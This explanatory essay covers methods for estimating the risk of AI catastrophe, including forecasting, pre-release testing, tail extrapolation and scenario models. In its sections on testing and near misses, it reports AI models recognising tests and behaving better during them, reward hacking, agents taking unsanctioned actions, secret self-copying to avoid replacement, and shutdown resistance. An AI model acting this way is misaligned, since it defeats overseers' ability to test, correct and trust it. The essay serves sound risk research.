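Scientists can sometimes calculate the risk of an event that has never happened. They can work out how often large asteroid impacts should occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes another case from 1942, when physicists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might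 ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the heat would escape faster than the reactions could produce it, and the first test went ahead three years later.

No comparable theory links the abilities of an AI system to the chance that it will destroy humanity. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) attempts a partial substitute by classifying the ways humanity might survive advanced AI and deriving rough probabilities of destruction from them. This makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but somebody still has to judge how likely each kind of survival is. Scenario-based risk models also depend on such judgments when they lack data for a step.

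Lists of scenarios are also incomplete. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that analysts have not anticipated many of the possible harms. A total based only on listed scenarios would omit those harms.

A common argument for using numerical estimates is that refusing to give a number still implies one. A government that licenses a model without further tests acts as though the risk is small enough to accept, even if no official has written down a figure. A written figure at least lets other people challenge it, whereas two officials can agree that a risk is "low" while one means 5 per cent and the other one in a million.

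Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that stating numbers removes this vagueness. They mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. The reply also proves less than it seems to, because a decision to license implies at most that the probability is below some limit, and a decision made under a rule that doesn't use probabilities would not imply even that.

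### No way to check the forecasters

People trust weather forecasts without understanding the models, so a good record could make up for the lack of a theory, but records provide little evidence of how well someone forecasts rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1 per cent chance, and none of them happens. If she is right about every event, the chance of this result is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. If the true chance of each event is only 0.1 per cent, the chance of this result is about 90 per cent, so it would be unsurprising in either case.

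If a forecaster gives each of 300 events a 1 per cent chance and none of them happens, the result is hard to reconcile with her forecasts, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is just under 5 per cent. For forecasts of 0.1 per cent, the same test would take about 3,000 questions. Nobody has hundreds of settled questions about AI catastrophes, and nobody would be alive to score a forecast of extinction that came true.

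Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1 per cent. With a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95 per cent confident that the first forecaster would score higher. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

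That conclusion is too strong, because the test mixes a few exaggerated forecasts with a huge number of accurate ones. Someone who checked only the second forecaster's 1 per cent predictions would expect about 20 events in 2,000 questions and find about 10, which would usually be enough to show that the forecasts were too high. But nobody has close to 2,000 questions about rare disasters, so the objection still holds in practice.

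Forecasting skill does not necessarily carry over from one subject to another, so a person who predicts elections well may not be able to predict AI catastrophes. Past results cannot show whom to believe in the 2022 tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

Asking forecasters about disasters of many sizes is a promising way to test their judgment. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the deaths of 10 per cent of humanity. Smaller losses will happen often enough to show which forecasters are too gloomy or too relaxed. The systems currently put the chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050.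 Accurate forecasts of smaller losses would make these figures more credible, though the largest disasters might have different causes.

### Uncertainty in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules give unsure forecasters a reason to choose higher numbers. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

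The scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting the average of the risks they consider possible, weighted by likelihood, which is also the right figure to use in an expected-loss calculation. A forecaster who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent does best by reporting about 2.6 per cent. That figure does not exaggerate her view of the risk, although it is not the risk she considers most likely.

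In a note to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive and set them aside, arguing that the people who want to restrict AI must justify their estimates. This principle assigns the burden of proof but provides no evidence that the risk is low. Somebody else could place the burden on developers, as regulators do with manufacturers of new medicines.

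A reader who commented below the essay made the main counterargument. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, then Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in the essay's claims that restrictions on AI development are "unnecessary" and would make matters worse. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, but the reader asked why governments should not also make sure that their policies would be adequate if the risk were high. This objection succeeds, because unreliable forecasts should make policymakers less confident that the risk is low as well as less confident that it is high.

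### Pathways instead of one number

In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of disaster are sceptical of p(doom) but accept that AI brings real dangers. They want analysts to start instead by examining each route to catastrophe and the assumptions behind it. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and reducing them takes less sweeping measures than either side supposes.

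They also object to using extinction as the standard. They cite a 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads. They say such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. The same study found it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases to heat the climate. A government that ranked dangers only by their potential to kill everyone could therefore end up worrying more about secret greenhouse gas production than about nuclear war.

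Studying the pathways to catastrophe helps policymakers choose what to do more than a single probability does. For example, studying how someone could engineer an epidemic leads to DNA suppliers, which the law can require to screen their orders, whereas policymakers could not derive such a measure from a p(doom) of 10 per cent. But a government with a limited budget still has to decide which pathways to prioritise, so it needs at least a rough idea of how likely each one is. The epidemic forecasts combine both approaches, because experts estimated the probability of a defined event with and without specific safeguards.

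### Which uses survive the criticism

Expert probabilities can help rank risks, because a bias that raises every estimate by a similar amount leaves their order unchanged. In the Delphi study, weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top both when specialists estimated severity and when the whole panel chose its greatest concerns. The two rankings agreed less lower down, where over-reliance on AI was eighth by concern but twentieth by severity.

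Small differences between even the top-ranked risks mean little, because their confidence intervals overlap. The 95 per cent interval was 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 12.1 to 24.8 per cent for the centralisation of power. A government can use the ranking to decide which group of risks to examine first, but not how to divide its budget among them, particularly since Saeri and colleagues did not ask which safeguards would work.

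They can also help track change. If the same people answer the same question every year, a rise in their estimates is informative even if the estimates themselves are wrong. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, compares this with the surveys of economic forecasters that have run since the 1960s. Tracking change this way works only if the questions and the reporting stay consistent. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which describes its expert panel, the institute had to correct a result it had reported as a probability, because the question had asked people to predict what others would conclude. Even with a consistent question, published medians may influence later answers, and estimates can rise because of alarming news alone.

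*Conditional forecasts* are the most useful for policy because they describe what difference an action would make. In the influenza scenario, the experts' estimate of the risk rose by 0.95 percentage points with AI and fell by 0.85 points with DNA screening and stronger model safeguards. Somebody who distrusts the starting figure of 0.3 per cent can still learn that the experts expected these measures to remove about nine tenths of the added risk. This is still an opinion, but researchers can test parts of it, for example by placing suspicious orders with DNA suppliers.

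A single estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe is not reliable enough to use in an expected-loss calculation. The expected loss from extinction is about eight times as large with the AI experts' median as with the superforecasters', and we cannot tell from either group's record which to use. Relying on a fixed cut-off is no safer. Saeri and colleagues treat 10 per cent only as a convenient reference level, and warn that small changes to their definitions could move some risks above or below it.

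Low probabilities aren't a good reason to do nothing either, because a forecaster may give one on the expectation that governments will intervene. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if people were certain to deflect any asteroid that threatened the Earth, the chance of extinction from one would be close to zero, but only because they acted.

The government should therefore ask experts how likely a misuse catastrophe is if it licenses the model now, and how likely if it waits for a year of tests. It should publish the full range of answers with the reasons behind them, then check whether it would make the same decision at both ends of the range. If it would not, the government cannot rely on the forecasts alone.

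## What tests and incidents reveal about rare failures

A year of testing would give the government in the licensing example observations of the model itself, which expert forecasts lack. Testers could send the model thousands of requests and count the harmful answers. This works well for common failures, but if a failure is so rare that no tester sees it, the count is zero and someone has to decide how to interpret that result.

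### The rule of three

When a model fails in none of n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. This is the *rule of three*. A model with failure rate p has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through n trials without failing. The limit is the failure rate at which that probability drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

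Suppose a model answers safely in all 100,000 trials. Its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. If people used it a billion times a week, it could fail up to 30,000 times in that week. To bring that limit down to three failures a week, testers would need a billion trials without a failure.

The 30,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. The 95 per cent confidence means that a model whose rate was at or above the limit would produce such a clean record at most about one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below the limit.

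Real tests often don't meet the rule's conditions. The trials must be independent, so asking 1,000 questions 100 times each does not count as 100,000 trials. They must also resemble real use, and the testers must notice every failure. If they miss half, the limit doubles from 3 to 6 in 100,000.

### Per use, per year or per person

A failure rate per use can make a danger look small. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out that the Act's definition of risk leaves open which event the probability refers to. It could be the chance that a single interaction causes harm, or the chance that at least one interaction does during the year.

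Suppose one use in 100 billion leads to a severe harm, and people use the model 52 billion times a year. The expected number of severe harms is 0.52 a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.52), or about 40 per cent. If a billion people share the uses equally, the chance that a given person's uses cause such a harm is about one in 2 billion a year. A developer could truthfully publish any of these figures, but readers would react to them very differently. For a licence, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole time the model is in use.

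When nobody has observed a harm, the same data can also yield different estimates of its probability. Gasiola and colleagues explain that a frequentist may read zero failures as zero probability, while a Bayesian starts from a prior estimate and can end up above zero. After 100,000 trials without a failure, the frequentist estimate is zero, one common Bayesian method gives 5 in a million, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 30 in a million.

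The Act leaves much of the assessment to the companies that supply or use AI systems. Gasiola and colleagues warn that these companies may engage in "risk hacking" by choosing whichever interpretation suits them. A company that treats zero observed failures as zero risk has a reason to collect less data. The rule of three removes that incentive, because 100 trials without a failure still leave an upper limit of 3 per cent on the failure rate, and lowering it takes more trials. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

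### Replaying real conversations

Developers often test models with deliberately difficult requests, which show how a model can fail but not how often it will. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more representative method tried at OpenAI. The researchers took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations to see how accurate their forecasts had been.

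The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Most forecasts were within two to five times the real rate. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. But a regulator would most want to know about the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the forecasts were better for 8 of those.

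The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", one way models exploit flaws in their training rewards. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which better engineering might reduce.

They also set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003 per cent of conversations, the same 3 in 100,000 as in the earlier calculation. Even a company with access to real conversations could therefore miss a new behaviour that occurs thousands of times a week.

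### Making rare failures easier to find

Testers can measure rarer failures by making them more common and then correcting for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that does this using deliberately unsafe versions of a model. With only 500 samples, it can estimate a chance of around one in 10,000 that a given request will produce a harmful answer. If testers took 500 samples from the original model instead, they would see no harmful answer about 95 per cent of the time.

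Another approach reaches rare failures in stages. For example, testers keep the worst tenth of a model's responses, generate prompts similar to those that produced them, and keep the worst tenth of the new responses. After four rounds, the remaining responses have a probability of about one in 10,000. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to measure how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They generated the prompts mathematically instead of taking them from users, and they caution that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the failures occur in real use.

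### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Testers can also extrapolate from requests that come close to causing a failure. A model's answers vary, so it may refuse the same request 999 times and comply once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer to a particular request its *elicitation probability*. They measure it by repeating the request, or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text. This shows which requests are most likely to get a harmful answer, even if none has yet.

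They then look at how the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of requests grows. If it is written as a power of ten, the exponent tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests increases tenfold. In this invented example, each exponent is three quarters of the one before:

| Number of requests | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
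| 100 | −4 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% | Forecast |

To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log S = a × score + b

S is the share of requests with a higher score, and a and b are the values that best fit the line. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives the forecast for the worst of n requests.

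The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 per cent of the time. Across all their tests of the worst request, including those with smaller samples, the share was 72 per cent. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

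Jones and colleagues also found that the overall risk can be high even when each request is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63 per cent.

A later test of the method had worse results. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used it on real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic to forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, extrapolating from 250 prompts to 2,050 gave a figure about 60 times too low.

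They explain that the method works only if the straight line continues beyond the test data and the test includes the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts will probably contain none of these, whereas 10 billion uses will contain about 100. If these prompts are unlike the rest, a line fitted to the others will not predict the failures they cause.

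Small samples can also mislead testers about the shape of the tail. In a 2,000-prompt pilot for *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026), disturbing a model's inputs seemed to make the tail of its toxicity scores much fatter. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was about 30 times smaller. Zhou also found that the scores appeared fat-tailed only because the scale stopped at 1, and that the tails were thin on a scale without that limit.

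Extrapolation is therefore useful for finding weaknesses to repair before release, but the evidence does not support relying on it to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Jones and colleagues extrapolated at most a thousandfold, whereas a government that had tested 100,000 requests would need to extrapolate ten-thousandfold to cover one week with a billion uses.

### Attackers and new versions

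These forecasts assume that later requests will resemble the ones in the test. Attackers break that assumption because they keep changing their requests until one works. Even if only one ordinary request in 100 million would expose a weakness, someone who has found it may be able to exploit it every time, and that person can tell others.

For deliberate misuse, a more useful measure is how much time and skill an attacker needs to find a weakness. Developers study this through *red teaming*, in which people or other models play the attacker. In the licensing example, a single successful attacker could cause the catastrophe, so the government would probably learn more from a year of skilled red teaming than from 100 million ordinary requests.

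Test results can also go out of date when developers release a new version. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, so its absence from tests of earlier models would have given false reassurance. So a regulator cannot simply pool trials of the old version with trials of the new one.

Training meant to make a model's failures more predictable can also make them more likely. Schwarzer and Niekum trained a small model so that testers could better forecast its chance of revealing a secret password. When they left a safeguard out of the training, the forecasts improved, but the model's highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11 per cent to more than 50 per cent. With the safeguard, that chance fell sharply.

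### Models that recognise tests

More testing does not help if a model recognises the tests and behaves better during them. Such a model might refuse every dangerous request that looks like a test but comply with some that look real. If it passed 3 billion trials, the rule of three would put its failure rate below one in a billion, although its real failure rate might be much higher.

Models sometimes recognise tests, but replaying real conversations reduces the problem. In the study by Williams and colleagues, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real ones, and much less often than in traditional tests. The method is harder to apply to *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers, because a realistic replay also has to recreate the files, websites and other programs the agent used.

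Many tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers may not predict how an agent built on the same model would act. In one of their examples, a short description tells the model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent might instead find the news in one email among office chat, policy documents and files, and nobody would ask it to choose. They acknowledge that their evidence is still preliminary.

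Researchers also disagree about how well models understand their own situation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and found that the evidence leaned against models having this understanding. A model may recognise a public test only because it saw the questions during training, not because it understands that it is being tested. The difference matters less to a regulator, because the test result is misleading if the model changes its behaviour for either reason.

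### Near misses

Some AI agents reached real computer systems without permission in 2026. None of these incidents led to a catastrophe, but they are evidence about how one could happen. An accident that kills many people usually requires several safeguards to fail, and a near miss shows that at least one of them can fail.

The expected number of catastrophes per year is the number of near misses per year multiplied by the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe. Scenario models divide this path into more steps. Incidents are much more useful for estimating the first number than the second. Suppose there are 20 near misses and none becomes a catastrophe. If they are independent and equally dangerous, the chance that the next one becomes a catastrophe could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

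Researchers can count known incidents, but to calculate a rate they would also need to know how many times people had used similar agents and how many incidents went unnoticed or undisclosed. Developers may also change their safeguards after an incident, which makes the earlier rate a poorer guide to the future.

Controlled tests provide a failure rate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent, even if the runs were independent.

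That rate applies to the particular models, tasks, tools and permissions in those runs, so it does not mean that 8 per cent of ordinary uses would involve an unsanctioned action. A chatbot asked for a recipe has far less opportunity to do harm than an agent given control of a computer. A run may also contain many steps, so a rate per run differs from a rate per action.

The step from an unsanctioned action to a catastrophe is larger still. An agent might break a rule without hurting anyone, for example by opening a file it was supposed to leave alone. To cause mass deaths, it would also need access to something dangerous, the ability to use it, and enough time before anyone stopped it. The 10 runs are good evidence that agents can exceed their permissions, but they cannot show how often an agent that did so would also meet these other conditions.

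### Loss of control and the record so far

Uuk and colleagues reviewed the evidence for eight properties of AI models that could contribute to a loss of control, including deception, resistance to shutdown and the ability to make working copies of themselves. Three of the researchers judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the property fully and applied outside the laboratory. They rated six properties "weakly plausible" and models' understanding of their own situation "weakly implausible". The evidence on self-copying was contradictory.

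These ratings describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. They also depend on judgement, since under stricter scoring six of the eight properties would be rated only "speculative". Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, but they rated no study highly for how well its results apply to real use. They suggest that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities both realistically and responsibly.

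Uuk and colleagues ask policymakers to treat their findings as a baseline for monitoring, not an upper limit on the risk, because more capable systems may behave differently. They also question the argument that the lack of a catastrophic demonstration leaves plenty of time to prepare. The absence of a catastrophe so far does not set an upper limit on the risk either.

ChatGPT was released nearly four years ago. Even if each year were an independent trial with the same risk, four years without a catastrophe would rule out only annual probabilities above about 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The years were not equivalent trials, because the models people used in the fourth year were far more capable than those in the first.

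## Building a probability from a scenario, step by step

Engineers often estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into smaller events, estimating the probability of each and combining the results. Researchers have begun to do the same for AI. The method makes it easy to see where the final estimate comes from, but that estimate can still be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

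### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

A *fault tree* starts from the accident and works backwards to its causes. Suppose engineers want to know how often a hospital will lose all its power. The public supply has to fail, and the hospital's generator has to fail to start, either because its battery is dead or because its fuel tank is empty. Say the public supply fails in one year out of ten, the battery is dead 2 per cent of the time and the tank is empty 1 per cent of the time:

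chance that the generator does not start = 1 − (0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 3%

chance of losing all power in a year = 10% × 3% = 0.3%

If every event must happen, the engineers multiply the probabilities. If any one event is enough, they calculate the probability that none happens and subtract it from 1.

An *event tree* runs forwards instead. It might start with the public supply failing, then branch on whether the generator starts and whether the ventilators' batteries last until the supply returns. Each path leads to an outcome with its own probability. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree was a 1975 study of accidents at American nuclear reactors.

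Multiplying probabilities gives the wrong answer when one cause makes several parts fail. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the nuclear plant's outside power, and the tsunami it triggered flooded most of the backup generators. Multiplying the two failure rates as if they were unrelated would have made the combination seem almost impossible.

A *Bayesian network* can represent such connections with arrows from each event to the events it affects. For the hospital, arrows would run from poor maintenance to the dead battery and to the empty tank. If an inspector finds the tank empty, poor maintenance becomes more likely, and so does a dead battery.

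These tools suit reactors better than AI models. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers fit a model's internal structure to data, so they have no blueprint from which to work out how it could fail. Analysts partly avoid this problem when they study misuse, because most of the steps concern what people do with the model.

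### From a scenario to a number

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI adapt these tools to AI. The group first applied them to cyberattacks and published the results in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

The analysts begin by choosing scenarios. Combining the kinds of attacker, target and attack in their lists would give 560 possibilities, from which they picked nine that seemed plausible and representative. They then split each scenario into four quantities:

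expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The analysts break the chance of success down further into the steps of an attack, such as entering a network and moving through it. For each quantity, they first estimate a baseline without AI, using past incidents and other records. To check the process, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert for review, and he objected to all three.

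The analysts next estimate how much AI changes each quantity. They link the steps to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. One benchmark, Cybench, consists of 40 hacking puzzles. The analysts pick a puzzle and ask experts to suppose that it is the hardest one a model can solve. The experts then estimate how likely a criminal group with that model would be to complete a given step. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. By repeating the question for harder puzzles, the analysts get a scale for converting a later model's test score into an estimate of risk.

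Finally, the analysts combine the ranges in a *Monte Carlo simulation*. In each run, a computer picks one expert, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. After many runs, the results show how widely the expected damage could vary. The results cover the experts' uncertainty about averages but not year-to-year swings, so Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates risks with fat tails.

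In seven of the nine cyber scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs, where AI helps write personalised emails. In some scenarios, AI mainly brought in more attackers, while in others it made each attack more likely to succeed.

The nine human experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other scenarios, the analysts had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of amounts, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the two groups' results for the increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

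The simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages. This may partly explain why AI appeared to reduce the risk in the other two scenarios. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which they publish so that other experts can say where they disagree.

### A worked example

In the licensing example, the government could use the same approach to estimate the chance of a misuse catastrophe that kills 10 million people. The table shows one route, in which a group makes and releases a pathogen. All the numbers are invented, and each percentage is conditional on the group having completed the earlier steps.

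| Step | Without the new model | With the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try in a year | 4 | 5 |
| The group works out a usable plan | 10% | 20% |
| It obtains the materials undetected | 20% | 20% |
| It makes the pathogen | 5% | 10% |
| It releases the pathogen before anyone intervenes | 50% | 50% |
| The outbreak kills 10 million people | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of catastrophe in a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

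With the model, the chance that a single attempt leads to catastrophe is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0001

With the model, each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of causing the catastrophe, although no single step has a chance below one in 20. With five attempts a year, the yearly chance is about one in 2,000. The marginal risk is the difference between the columns with and without the model, or 4 in 10,000 a year. With the model, one more group makes an attempt each year, and the chance of success doubles at two steps. Each change is modest, but together they make the catastrophe five times as likely.

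Multiplying the percentages is correct only if each one assumes the earlier steps succeeded. An expert who estimates how often groups can make a pathogen may be thinking of all groups, including those that could never have worked out a plan. But a group that has completed the earlier steps is probably more skilled than average.

In the extreme case, the percentages for planning, materials and laboratory work would all be shares of all groups, and every group able to do the laboratory work could also do the planning and get the materials. The chance of completing all three steps would then be 10 per cent, whereas multiplying the percentages gives 0.4 per cent. The yearly risk would rise from one in 2,000 to about one in 80.

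Splitting a scenario into many steps can also make the risk look too small. Ten steps at 80 per cent each give an overall probability of 11 per cent, while ten at 97 per cent give 74 per cent. An analyst reluctant to call any step nearly certain will therefore get a low overall probability just by adding steps. Murray and colleagues note that a finer breakdown also leaves out ways of completing a step that an expert would have allowed for when judging the step as a whole.

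The table leaves out every other route to mass death, including chemical weapons and attacks on infrastructure. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues set the probability of any route they did not model to zero, though they acknowledge that such routes exist. If the government had modelled only one of six equally likely routes, its total would be about a sixth of the true risk.

### A trial of novices in a laboratory

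Most of the numbers in such a chain are judgements, but researchers have measured how much AI helps with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and gave no instruction beyond training in safety and the use of language models.

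Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. These are far too few to show which group did better. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants.

After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

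In the worked example, the model doubled the chance of making the pathogen. Replacing that doubling with the lower end of the trial's interval gives a marginal risk of about 0.9 in 10,000 a year, and using the upper end gives about 5.6 in 10,000. The risk estimate therefore varies sixfold with every other number fixed, even though this input is one of the best measured.

The trial also provides a rare check on expert judgement. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both success rates, and the large benefit they expected from AI did not appear.

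Benchmark scores would have been misleading too. The participants could use OpenAI's o3, which had matched top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. But novices struggled to get accurate help with some tasks, and both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single language model.

This is not strong evidence that AI is safe in this respect. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked, more participants reached the stage in the AI group than in the other group, so with more time, more of the AI group might have finished the core tasks too.

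The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result does not cover every step needed to obtain a weapon, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or avoid the police.

### Why the mean matters more than the typical value

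Once analysts have a range of possible risks, they have to decide how to summarise it. Suppose the government is 90 per cent confident that licensing a model carries a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, and 10 per cent confident that it carries a 10 per cent risk. The overall probability is the mean:

(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 10%) = 1.09%

The median, or middle value, is only 0.1 per cent, but the mean is the right figure for a decision. If 1,000 governments were in this position, about 900 would face the low risk, and on average 0.9 of them would suffer a catastrophe. The other 100 would face the high risk, and about 10 of them would suffer one. The total is 10.9 in 1,000, or 1.09 per cent, which is the mean. More than nine tenths of it comes from the high-risk case, which the government considers unlikely.

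The same problem arises with individual inputs, because experts tend to report the value they think most likely. For amounts with no natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues calculate the mean from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If an expert thinks there are most likely 20 attackers but could be anywhere from 10 to 90, the mean is 30. An analyst who used the most likely value for every quantity in a long chain could greatly underestimate the expected damage.

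In the 2022 essay *Dissolving AI Risk*, Alex Bates took the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's six-step model of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, collected a range of estimates for each step and ran a simulation. Most of the simulated risks were low and a few were high. Bates summarised them with the geometric mean of the odds, which came to about 1.6 per cent, well below the ordinary mean.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The geometric mean of ten odds is the tenth root of their product. For nine risks of 0.1 per cent and one of 10 per cent, the result is about 0.16 per cent, roughly a seventh of the ordinary mean.

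Critics objected that the geometric mean is the wrong average here. Someone who is unsure which of several risk estimates is correct needs the ordinary mean, as the example of the 1,000 governments shows. The geometric mean can be sensible for pooling forecasts from several people, because it limits the influence of a single very high answer.

The critics are right. If the simulation draws each step independently, the mean of the simulated risks equals the product of the steps' means. Simulating the uncertainty therefore does not lower the expected risk, and the low figure comes from the choice of average. The simulation is still useful for showing how much of the danger lies in a minority of cases, which researchers could then try to identify.

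### When the model itself is wrong

A simulation covers uncertainty about the numbers in a model but not the possibility that the model has the wrong structure. Before Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, physicists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons because they assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. It reacted, and the explosion was about 15 megatons. More precise values for the other inputs would not have revealed the mistake.

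Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg offer a way to allow for such mistakes in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which uses the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as its main example. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the calculation is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand:

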